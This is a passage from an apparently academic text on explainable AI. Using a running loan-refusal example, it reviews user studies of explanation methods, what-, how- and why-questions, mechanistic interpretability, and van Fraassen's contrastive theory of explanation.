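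Forty people took part with a moderator watching, and another 107 online. After exploring the explanations, they wrote 50 to 100 words about how the system worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The online group also rated it at the start, after seeing predictions without explanations.

| Stage | Mean rating, moderated | Mean rating, online |
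|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have given about 1.9, since six questions had five options and two had three. So participants had learned something, but not nearly as much as they thought. The online group ended with a lower opinion of their understanding than they had before seeing any explanations.

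Writing an account lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members also spent more time on it. Answering the questions didn't lower the ratings significantly in either group. People apparently couldn't tell that they were getting most of the answers wrong until somebody showed them. That is a serious problem for a bank that gives out explanations but never tests whether people understand them. Warren and colleagues (2023) found a similar illusion with an AI system that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

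Chromik and colleagues tested participants' predictions only after they had seen the explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped. The explanations also covered individual borrowers, while the questions required understanding how the system behaved in general. Participants had to generalize from individual cases on their own, as most users of such explanations do.

This system also shows how a memorised table could defeat the test. Five of the seven facts had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so the system could distinguish only

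$$2^5 \times 3 \times 4 = 384$$

kinds of borrower. Anyone who had memorised its output for each of them would have answered all eight questions correctly, without being able to say why a single borrower was risky.

### Changing the input

Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the participant already knows. The examiner changes part of the input and asks what the system would do. For example, Ada knows that the bank refused her when she owed 20,000. The examiner asks whether it would still refuse her if she owed 10,000. The correct answer is no, because her score would rise to 6.

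A person who has memorised only the bank's past decisions can't answer unless the altered file happens to match one of them. A complete table still works, because the altered borrower is already among its 384 rows. To catch someone relying on such a table, the examiner has to change the system instead of the borrower. Suppose the bank lowered its threshold from 5 to 3. Ada would now get the loan, which she can work out if she knows that her score was 3, but not from a table that lists only refusals and approvals.

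Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both kinds of simulation to compare five explanation methods. They worked with small neural networks. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their findings about particular methods are mostly of historical interest now, but their design deals with several of the problems above.

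Besides LIME, the five methods included Anchor, which found conditions under which the output would almost certainly stay the same. The Decision Boundary method edited an input step by step until the output flipped. The Prototype method showed a similar known case, and a Composite method combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Explained cases never appeared among the test questions, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted output and would have revealed the answer. Hase and Bansal made sure that the network was wrong as often as it was right, so participants couldn't succeed by judging the reviews for themselves. In the counterfactual test, participants saw the original input and output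 and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They saw an explanation only in the second round.

Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics produced 2,166 usable responses. The data showed clear improvements in only two places:

- With data about people's incomes, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 71 per cent, with a margin of error of 8.8 points.
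- In counterfactual tests, the Prototype method raised accuracy by 9.5 points from a baseline of about 63 per cent, with a margin of 8.6 points.

Even these results deserve some caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons (five methods, two kinds of data and two kinds of test). At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of the twenty would look significant even if none of the methods worked. Participants may also have done slightly better because they saw the same examples a second time, although the small changes for most methods suggest that this didn't help much.

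The network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. The rating flipped to negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid events" replaced "human events". Anchor had explained the original rating by the presence of "bittersweet". From this, participants could learn what was enough to keep the rating positive, but they also needed to know what would happen without that word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right after participants had seen explanations.

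Participants also rated, on a 7-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. For the income data, the Prototype method received the lowest average rating of the five, although it did best in the counterfactual tests overall. Hase and Bansal also checked whether participants were more often right about cases whose explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. A modest link between ratings and accuracy could therefore still exist, but the results gave developers little reason to expect that choosing an explanation method by its ratings would improve users' predictions.

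### Using the explanation

The most demanding test is a task that the explanation didn't prepare the person for. The clerk could get ten files, three of them with typing errors, and try to find the errors from the scores. Ada could try to show that the bank had broken its own rule. A memorised table or sentence is of little use for either task. Such tests also come closest to what people want explanations for.

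People can succeed at a task without understanding the explanation they were given. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites an experiment in which factory inspectors checked circuit boards with the help of an AI system. When the system added a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its assessment, the inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective boards, rose from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. They also caught 93 per cent of the defects instead of 82, without slowing down. But the heatmap may have helped only by showing inspectors where to look. An inspector could use it well without knowing why the system had marked one area and not another.

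If the factory only wants to catch defects, it hardly matters whether inspectors know what the system's marks depend on. But if the system started marking the wrong areas, inspectors who didn't know this might not notice. A task therefore tests understanding best when it includes some cases where the explanation or the system is wrong.

### A study of perceived understanding

Truss and colleagues themselves collected only ratings. They wanted to know whether a language model could help people who struggle to read the charts that explanation methods produce. In August 2026 they recruited 128 participants online and showed them seven charts, each from a different scenario, including credit risk, heart attacks, bike rentals and the circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and each order was used half the time.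 After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the predictive model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

With the written explanations, average ratings rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, most for the circuit boards. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than regular users. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every check for attention and honesty, but the gains among those 75 were slightly larger, so careless answers probably don't explain the result. An earlier run in October 2025, with 63 other participants and explanations by GPT-4o, gave similar results.

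The study is good evidence that such explanations make people feel they understand more, but it can't show that they do, because no participant had to predict an output or find an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could reflect either a better grasp of the charts or an illusion of understanding.

Their analysis of trust doesn't settle whether people understood. People whose ratings of understanding rose also tended to give higher ratings of trust, and this link accounted statistically for almost all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But the same people gave both ratings while looking at the same page, so a plausible, well-written text could have raised both without teaching them anything.

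The content of the explanations raises another doubt. The language model was instructed to include any relevant accuracy improvements from the original studies, so participants who saw the circuit board with its explanation read how much heatmaps had improved the inspectors' accuracy. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works.

Weisberg and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to separate these possibilities. Researchers could show some participants the chart with a text of the same length that only repeats its contents in technical language. If their ratings rose just as much, the increase would be little evidence of the explanations' quality. A more direct check would be to give participants another circuit board, with the fault in a different place, and ask them where the heatmap would turn yellow. For future work, Truss and colleagues recommend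 comprehension checks, error-detection tasks, and measures of whether people rely on the system's advice.

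## What, how and why questions

Ada may be able to predict the bank's decision on any file an examiner gives her without knowing whether people with debts like hers usually fail to repay. She would then understand what the bank's rule does, but not why a bank would want it. English speakers mark this difference with the words "what", "how" and "why", and several researchers have tried to build an exact scheme from these words. Their schemes don't agree, so the same question can count as a "how" question in one scheme and a "why" question in another.

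### Sorting questions by the reasoning they need

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveys what researchers in explainable AI can learn from philosophy and the social sciences. He sorts questions by the reasoning needed to answer them, building on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

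A what-question asks which event happened. Answering it may require inferring something unobserved from what people have observed. For example, if the bank's envelope is too thin to hold a contract, Ada can guess that the bank has refused her. A how-question asks for the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. Without her debt, Ada would have scored 9, so the debt is one of these causes. Her single year in the job isn't, because without it she would have scored 2.

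To answer a why-question, someone has to imagine different events in place of those that happened. With no debts but an income of only 10,000, Ada would have scored 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, and the bank would still have refused her. Miller considers this the most demanding kind of reasoning because it also involves the reasoning used to answer what-questions and how-questions.

In Ada's case, "how" and "why" questions look much alike. Both involve changing something and checking whether the refusal still follows, and the bank's formula reduces both to the same sort of calculation. The difference appears when an unrecorded factor also affected the outcome. Suppose loan officers may overrule the score. To learn how debt affects approvals in general, a researcher could pay off 10,000 of debt for some randomly chosen applicants and count how many more of them get loans. That wouldn't show whether Ada would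 have got hers, because her loan officer may have been unusually strict that day. To find that out, the researcher would have to reconstruct her case, including how strict the officer was, and change only the debt.

Miller also counts what-if questions as how-questions, but Grimm and Woodward take the ability to answer them as a sign that someone understands *why*. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which models mathematically how people choose their answers to "why?", is closer to Grimm and Woodward's view. In its model, why-questions request causal information, which listeners often want so that they can control what happens. This fits Ada, who mostly wants to know what she would have to change when she asks the clerk why the bank refused her.

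"Why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller reports from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, not for a purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. If Ada asks why the bank takes off three points for every 10,000 of debt, a "how come?" answer is that an analyst fitted the weights to old records, and a "what for?" answer is that the bank wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay.

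A why-question also takes something for granted. Miller cites Bromberger's analysis, in which "Why did the bank refuse Ada?" contains the yes-or-no question "Did the bank refuse Ada?" and presupposes that the answer is yes. If the bank's letter only asked for another payslip, no answer to her why-question could be correct, and the clerk should first tell her what happened. (The question also leaves open whether she is comparing the refusal with a full loan or, say, a smaller one.)

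### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision, argued that explaining an information-processing system requires answers at several levels. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register. It adds, and adding is appropriate because of facts about shopping. For example, customers expect to pay the same total whatever order they unload their goods in. One can then ask what procedure the machine uses to add, and which of its parts carry out that procedure.

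*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies these levels to AI systems. What-questions are about the function *f* that takes a system's inputs to its outputs. The bank's *f* turns the numbers 4, 2 and 1 into a score of 3 and a refusal. Why-questions are about the world outside the system, where some relationship *f′* holds between people's finances and how likely they are to repay. A good answer shows that *f* tracks *f′*. How-questions are about the steps between input and output, and where-questions are about the hardware that performs them.

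| Question | Miller's meaning | Ada's refusal | Zednik's meaning | Ada's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Which event happened? | The bank refused the loan. | Which function does the system compute? | 2 × income − 3 × debt + years, with a loan at 5 or more. |
| How? | Which causes, if removed, would have prevented it? | Her debt. Without it she would have scored 9. | By which steps does the system compute the function? | It doubles 4, subtracts 6, adds 1 and compares the result with 5. |
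| Why? | Would it still have happened if other events had taken place? | No, if she had owed 10,000 (score 6). Yes, if she had owed nothing and earned 10,000 (score 3). | What in the world makes the function appropriate? | Past borrowers with heavy debts often failed to repay, if that is true. |
| Where? | – | – | In which physical parts? | On a server in the bank's data centre. |

The columns differ so much because Miller and Zednik are explaining different things. Miller is mainly interested in single events, such as this refusal. Zednik wants to explain how a system behaves on all its inputs, and his why-answer doesn't mention Ada.

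Zednik illustrates the gap between "what" and "why" with a story that he thinks is probably apocryphal. A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. All the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under clouds, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. It sorted the photographs correctly, so a description of its outputs would not have revealed the problem. A heatmap of the pixels that mattered most would probably have shown clouds. To interpret it, people would need to recognise the clouds and know that they have nothing to do with which side a tank belongs to. Zednik concludes that making a system transparent often means looking at its surroundings as well as inside it.

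Heatmaps serve this purpose only when the highlighted pixels look like something people recognise. In another of Zednik's examples, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 2, and the important pixels look like a 2. But a credit network might rely on a pattern in applicants' files that nobody has a name for.

Two systems can also compute the same function in different ways. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. One strategy is to finish each bracket before using its result:

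$$2 - 3 = -1, \qquad -1 + 7 = 6, \qquad 5 - 6 = -1$$

Another is to keep a running total and flip the signs where the brackets require it:

$$5 - 2 = 3, \qquad 3 + 3 = 6, \qquad 6 - 7 = -1$$

Both methods give −1, so we can't tell from the final answer which one a network uses. But just after reading the 3, a network that finishes its brackets should hold the value −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such values off the first network's activations. The results fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that this shows which information is present at each moment but gives engineers no obvious way to change what the network does.

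### Who needs which answer

Zednik uses his four questions to work out what each person involved with an AI system needs to know. He adopts the six roles that Tomsett and colleagues distinguished, and their example of a bank that assesses risk automatically.

Operators, such as tellers, mostly have what-questions. They must know, for instance, that the system expects a date of birth with the year first, and which output to pass on. Executors use that output to make the decision, so they need to know what it means, such as that a value of 0.794 stands for a fairly high financial risk. Zednik therefore assigns why-questions to executors, as well as to applicants, examiners, and the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the system. An examiner might have to find out whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk.

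Creators need to know how the system works to repair and improve it. They may also need to know where its data is stored. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, for example, investigators may have to recover data from a computer that no longer runs. Other people occasionally ask where-questions too, since the law that protects an applicant's data can depend on which country the server is in.

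An answer that helps one of these people may be useless to another. "Enter the year first" is correct and gives the teller everything she needs, but an applicant could do nothing with it. An account of how the network combines its inputs may help the engineer improve the network but leave the executor unsure what 0.794 means. People also sometimes need an answer that Zednik's scheme assigns to someone else. Suppose the examiner's bank has removed birthplace from its files, but the network has learned to infer it from the applicant's address and work history. The examiner would have to look inside the network to find the problem. Zednik's earlier discussion assigns why-questions to examiners, but his conclusion assigns how-questions to examiners as well as creators. Examiners probably need answers to both kinds of question.

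Zednik's proposal for applicants is harder to accept. He thinks European data protection law may entitle them to know which factors led to a decision, such as a low income, but not how the system calculated it. He finds this restriction reasonable because people own their data, while the company owns the processes that handle it. He acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the law grants a right to explanation.

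Ada could learn from such an answer that her debt counted against her, and even that people with large debts often default. She still wouldn't know whether to pay off 5,000 or 15,000. For that she needs the function, or at least the part that covers her case, and Zednik calls a request for the function a what-question. His assignment of questions to roles works better if she wants to contest the decision, because she then needs to know whether debt really predicts default. So the question she should ask depends on her aim, not just on her role as an applicant. Zednik deliberately sets aside differences between people in the same role, which keeps his scheme simple but makes it less useful to a bank that has to write to Ada.

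### Can a what-answer explain?

Hempel and Oppenheim begin their paper by contrasting the question "why?" with "only the question 'what?'", and expect science to go beyond description. *On the Physical Explanation for Quantum Computational Speedup* (2013) says that van Fraassen also held that all explanations answer why-questions, but objects that people have other questions that call for explanation.

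Hempel agreed with part of this objection. In his later essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he grants that his models don't cover every use of the word "explain", such as explaining the rules of a contest. So a counterexample to them would have to come from a field that tries to explain events.

The philosopher William Dray observed that historians often explain what a collection of events amounted to. For example, they describe many events in fifteenth-century Italy as a renaissance, and many in eighteenth-century France as a revolution. These descriptions add no new events and name no causes. But even a reader who already knows about every riot and decree can learn something from "it was a revolution", because it presents the separate events as parts of a whole. Philosophers of history call this kind of explanation colligation.

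Hempel devoted a section of his essay to such "explanation by concept", and his model suggests a reply to Dray. Calling something a revolution names it without helping to explain it, unless revolutions have something in common, such as a tendency to follow a financial crisis of the state. If they do, the concept implies a generalization about revolutions, and the what-answer is an abbreviated why-answer.

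A diagnosis can explain a patient's symptoms or only rename them. A doctor who says that a child's fever, cough and rash are measles has told the parents a good deal, including that a virus is responsible and that the child's sister may catch it. A doctor who tells a patient with itchy skin that he has pruritus has only told him the medical word for itching. The patient may well go home satisfied, because people easily accept a label as an explanation.

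Hempel's reply doesn't address everything in Dray's example, though. Someone who has grasped that the events in France were a revolution can tell which events belonged to it. The abolition of feudal dues did, while the bad harvest of 1788 was at most one of its causes. This is the kind of ability Hills describes, and it doesn't depend on any law about revolutions. Someone with this ability seems to understand *what* happened, but to understand *why*, they would also need some information about causes, which the word "revolution" may not supply.

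Dray also drew attention to questions about how something could have happened at all, which people ask when an event seems impossible. Ada might hear that a man with her income and debts of 50,000 got a loan, and ask how that could be. The answer "He's been with the same employer for twelve years" resolves her confusion. It doesn't show that the bank had to give him the loan, because that would require the whole sum and the threshold. The answer is therefore incomplete in Hempel's model, but it may satisfy Ada, since she only wanted to know why her own reasoning had gone wrong.

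### Labels, circuits and training

Researchers who study a network's internals produce several kinds of answers, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a small network that contains the unit described earlier, whose output *u* is income − 3 × debt + years, or zero if that is negative. The network grants a loan if income plus *u* is at least 5. For Ada, *u* is 0 and the total is 4, so the network refuses her. If she owed only 10,000, *u* would be 2 and the total would be 6, so she would get the loan.

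A researcher might notice that the unit is active for applicants whose debts are small for their income and service, and label it "light debts". In large networks, researchers often find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. A label answers the what-question of what a feature responds to.

A label can be accurate without helping to explain any output. *Evaluating Explanations* cites evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders may have little effect on how well the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt stricter conditions, due to Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. In the bank's network, they would require the following of the unit:

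- Its value carries information about whether an applicant's debts are light.
- The network uses this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The unit can misrepresent. If an engineer sets it to 2 while the network processes Ada's file, the network should treat her as if her debts were light.

The last condition holds here, because Ada's total would rise to 6 and the network would approve her.

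A traced circuit goes further than a label by showing that income, debt and years feed into the unit, and that the unit and income together determine the decision. In Zednik's terms, this answers a how-question. His example is a study in which Bau and colleagues found units that corresponded to trees in networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees. Bau and colleagues could also remove unwanted visual artefacts this way, and creators want answers to how-questions so that they can make this kind of repair.

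The circuit still doesn't show why the network contains a "light debts" unit. Two banks could have networks with exactly the same weights, even though one bank trained its network to predict which borrowers would repay and the other trained its network to imitate a retired loan officer who distrusted anybody in debt. Every label and circuit would be the same at both banks, but the unit would exist at one because it helped to predict repayment and at the other because it helped to predict the officer's opinions. An examiner would care a great deal about this difference.

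An account of what training rewarded answers this why-question, and Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording think we should understand large networks mainly through how they learn. But that account can't replace a description of the circuit. In the tank story, training rewarded sorting tanks correctly, and the network did this by detecting the weather. Someone who knew only what training rewarded would have wrongly concluded that the network recognized tanks.

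### Does interpretability explain or only describe?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that mechanistic interpretability produces explanations. They define a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question, and they think tracing a mechanism can answer such a question. They borrow Bechtel and Abrahamsen's phrase for this, "explaining why by explaining how". They would say the circuit explains why the network refused Ada, whereas Zednik would say it shows how. The two sides differ in vocabulary, since both accept the same circuit as a good answer to the engineer.

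They do limit what counts as mechanistic interpretability. They contrast mechanistic explanations with explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. By that standard, "the unit is there to spot safe borrowers" isn't mechanistic interpretability, even if true and useful. They also exclude a theory by Varma and colleagues about why networks come to prefer some circuits during training, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of each circuit's efficiency. They don't claim that the work they exclude is worthless.

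They also make a more ambitious claim, that a network which handles new cases well already contains an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. They argue by analogy with a well-known defence of scientific theories. Physics makes very accurate predictions about things nobody has observed yet, which would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. Networks also make accurate predictions on new data, so, they argue, it would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. They apply the same argument to a researcher's account of a network. If the account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm it, then it probably describes what the network does.

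The argument gives good reason to expect some structure in a successful network, but that structure may not be what people hope for, as the tank story shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on faulty shortcuts. Whether the structure counts as an explanation before anyone describes it depends on whether one accepts Craver's view.

Their test for the researcher's account is more useful. They call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. For the sums with brackets, an account in which the network finishes each bracket first would predict every answer correctly. But if the network keeps a running total, that account gets the mechanism wrong, because it gives −1 at a point where the network holds 6.

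Researchers can't always apply this test decisively. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same task and published apparently valid explanations whose mechanisms contradict each other. At most one can be right about how the model works. The case shows that researchers can believe they have found the single correct account when they haven't, though it doesn't refute the view that one exists.

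Interpretability research is most at risk of describing a model without explaining it when it catalogues features. *Evaluating Explanations* compares a researcher who counts and sorts all the features in a model to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact. The paper rates sparse autoencoders as only partly causal and mechanistic, and circuits as fully so. The beetle comparison may be a little unfair to catalogues, because biologists needed to name species before they could ask how those species evolved. A list of labelled features can likewise give researchers the parts they need to trace a circuit. But until they trace one, they can't use the list to tell Ada whether her debt had anything to do with the refusal.

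## How a contrast settles what a why-question asks

In a well-known story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says it's because that's where the money is. As Kitcher notes in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Sutton answers a different version of the question from the one the priest had in mind. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, bakeries.

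An alternative such as earning an honest living is called a foil. The foils a questioner has in mind, which people rarely state, belong to the question's contrast class. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen made them part of a theory of explanation. One of his examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "He was hungry" is a good answer if the questioner wonders why Adam didn't hand the apple back to Eve, but a bad one if the questioner wonders why he didn't choose another fruit, since a pear would have filled him up too.

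### Topic, contrast class and relevance

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the proposition that the questioner wants explained. The contrast class $X$ is a set of propositions that contains the topic and its foils. The relevance relation $R$ determines what sort of fact counts as a reason.

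Suppose Ada asks why the bank refused her and not her friend Ben. The topic is that the bank refused Ada, and the only foil is that the bank refused Ben. She probably wants to know which facts in the two files affected the scores, so $R$ includes those facts and excludes the bank's motives for using a formula at all.

A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It is true if the topic $P_k$ is true, every foil is false, $A$ is true, and $A$ bears the relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class $X$. The word "because" only signals that $A$ is the kind of reason the questioner wanted. For example, van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If the questioner wants to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If they want a motive, he would say that he had no real reason, and that he got up from force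 of habit once the milkman had woken him.

A why-question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply. Ada's question therefore presupposes that the bank refused her, that it didn't refuse Ben, and that there is at least one relevant fact. If the bank refused Ben as well, no direct answer is true and the clerk should correct her instead. A question arises for someone only if their background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the foils are false, and doesn't rule out every possible answer.

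Specifying the contrast helps with an old puzzle about paresis, a disease that only a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop. Suppose a mayor has paresis, and his mother asks why he got it when his brothers didn't. His doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose every member of the mayor's country club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he got paresis when the other members didn't. Untreated syphilis doesn't explain that difference, and medicine has no better answer. Van Fraassen concludes that this question has no answer, although the mother's does. Kitcher criticises much of van Fraassen's theory but finds its account of when to reject a question convincing.

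### Ben and Carla

The bank scores each applicant as 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in the job, and grants a loan at 5 or more. Ada might compare herself with any of three people who got loans under this rule. The third is the man with heavy debts whose loan worried the engineer.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years | Score | Decision | Why Ada and not this applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
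| Ada | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Refused | – |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Approved | Her larger debt |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Approved | Her lower income |
| The man with heavy debts | 4 | 5 | 12 | 5 | Approved | Her shorter time in the job |

Ada's refusal and the formula are the same in every comparison. But "because of your debt" is a good answer if the comparison is with Ben, a bad one if it is with Carla, who owes exactly as much as Ada, and an absurd one if it is with the man who owes 50,000.

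It is hard to state in general what makes a fact a good answer to a contrastive question. Van Fraassen discusses Bengt Hannson's proposal that $A$ is a good answer if, given $A$, the topic is more probable than the members of the contrast class are on average. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this standard "she took vitamin C" would be a good answer to why a patient recovered, even if the vitamin did nothing. The length of a flagpole's shadow would also count as explaining the pole's height.

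Peter Lipton's Difference Condition avoids the problem with vitamin C by requiring a cause. Lipton holds that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. If the vitamin didn't cause the recovery, it can't be part of the answer.

In Ada's question about Ben, P is the bank's refusal of Ada, and Q is a refusal of Ben, which didn't happen. Ada's debt of 20,000 is a cause of P, because with a debt of 10,000 she would have got the loan. The corresponding event would be Ben's owing 20,000, which he doesn't, so her debt satisfies the condition. (We have to count standing facts such as debts as events here.) Her income is also a cause of P, since another 10,000 would have got her the loan, but Ben earns the same, so it doesn't satisfy the condition. In her question about Carla, Ada's income satisfies the condition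 and her debt doesn't, because Carla has the same debt but a higher income.

The condition is less helpful when Ada asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Her debt, her income and her short time in the job all meet the condition, which gives no way to rank them. The same problem arises if she compares herself with someone who earns more and owes less.

Whoever chooses the foil therefore has some control over the answer. A bank that didn't want to discuss incomes could compare every refused applicant with someone like Ben. Everything it told Ada would be true, but she might never learn that earning more would have helped.

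### The tower and the shadow

Even when people agree on the topic and the contrast class, they may want different kinds of reason. Van Fraassen borrows N. R. Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the corner.

Van Fraassen objects to combining these answers into one full explanation, because he thinks they compete. The planner takes the bad brakes for granted and imagines the corner without shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs for granted and imagines better brakes. His objection seems a little too strong, because both can be right that their change alone would have prevented the accident, and an investigator could report both. But the investigator would still have to know which changes people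 were interested in, since the accident also depended on countless other things, such as the invention of the wheel.

Van Fraassen also uses the relevance relation to address the flagpole problem, in which the height of a pole explains the length of its shadow but not the other way round. If this asymmetry depends on what people count as relevant in a context, a different context should be able to reverse it. He tries to show this with a short story.

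The narrator is having tea on the terrace of the Chevalier, an elderly French aristocrat, when the shadow of a tower moves towards his chair. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier says he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The height of the tower, the position of the sun and the laws of optics then determine the length of the shadow.

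That night a housemaid tells the narrator another version. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. If her version is true, the shadow explains the height of the tower.

Kitcher thinks the story of the tower doesn't answer the question Hempel's critics were really asking, which is why deriving the tower's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height. A full answer to the question about the height would cite the builder's plans, how well he carried them out and the fact that the tower has stayed up. By mentioning the shadow, the housemaid tells the narrator something about those plans.

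A small change to the story supports Kitcher. Suppose the Chevalier miscalculated and the shadow stops a yard short of the terrace. His vow would still explain why he built the tower that high, but the actual length of the shadow wouldn't. His desire for a shadow that reached the terrace explains the height, and he had that desire before the tower existed. Van Fraassen himself says that the relevant cause in the housemaid's version is a person's desires. So the story shows that a good answer to a question about a tower can mention its shadow, but not that an effect can explain its cause. In *The Pragmatics of explanation*, Cani (2016) defends van Fraassen on most points but concedes that the story doesn't solve the problem as it arose for Hempel's model.

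### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen's formal definition of a why-question puts no limits on $R$. Kitcher and Salmon (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, a paper they first published in 1987, argue that without such limits anything goes. Kitcher shows how to construct the absurd cases. Take any two truths, $A$ and $B$, and let

$$X = \{B, \neg B\}, \qquad R = \{\langle A, \langle B, X \rangle\rangle\}$$

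Here $R$ is a list with only one entry, which makes $A$ relevant to $B$. The topic $B$ is true, its only foil is false, and $A$ is a relevant truth, so "Because $A$" is a direct answer to "Why $B$?" For example, with a suitable $R$, "Because Paris is the capital of France" is a direct answer to "Why did the bank refuse Ada?"

Kitcher and Salmon's best-known example is less artificial. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and $R$ is the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions would then count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon think people today should reject the question, because according to modern science the stars have no such influence. They also argue that van Fraassen can't limit $R$ without accepting that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable facts, which his philosophy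 of science denies.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Alan Richardson in replying that van Fraassen had already limited $R$. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the context then selects among them. On this reading, van Fraassen would reject the Kennedy question for the same reason Kitcher and Salmon do. Lloyd and Anderson point out that Kitcher and Salmon quote the passage but apply it only to evaluating answers, not to the question itself.

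Cani gives the same reply to Kitcher's one-entry list, since no accepted science contains such a relation. He adds that an astrological explanation would be appropriate in a community whose accepted science included astrology. Lloyd and Anderson agree that people with no scientific grounds for ruling out the influence of the stars shouldn't reject the question. This fits van Fraassen's aim of describing how people ask for and judge explanations in light of what they accept, though some readers will see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

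The replies answer the cases of the stars and Paris, but Kitcher and Salmon had some grounds for their reading, because the limit isn't part of the formal definition and van Fraassen is much more permissive elsewhere. When he discusses why an electrical conductor has warped, he allows "even spells cast by witches" to count as relevant, because he leaves evaluating the answers for later.

Limiting $R$ to facts that accepted science connects with the topic would exclude the stars, but a more serious difficulty would remain. Optics connects the height of a pole with the length of its shadow in both directions, so the shadow's length might still count as explaining the pole's height. To exclude that, $R$ must also require that the fact being explained depend on the fact that explains it.

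Van Fraassen could say that we also learn from science what depends on what. The shadow would then fail to explain the pole because of that dependence, not because of the context, which would give Kitcher most of what he wanted. The two sides would still disagree about whether such dependence exists apart from our theories. Lloyd and Anderson argue that this disagreement makes no difference to how people explain things, because we can find out which relations are objective only through our theories. That seems right in Ada's case, since philosophers on either side would tell her the same things about her debt.

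Kitcher and Salmon's objection still holds in a weaker form. Van Fraassen's theory helps identify which question someone is asking, but it does not by itself determine which facts can answer it. Lipton's condition partly fills this gap by requiring a cause. Kitcher thinks a solution to the remaining problems could fit within van Fraassen's framework.

### Experiments with foils

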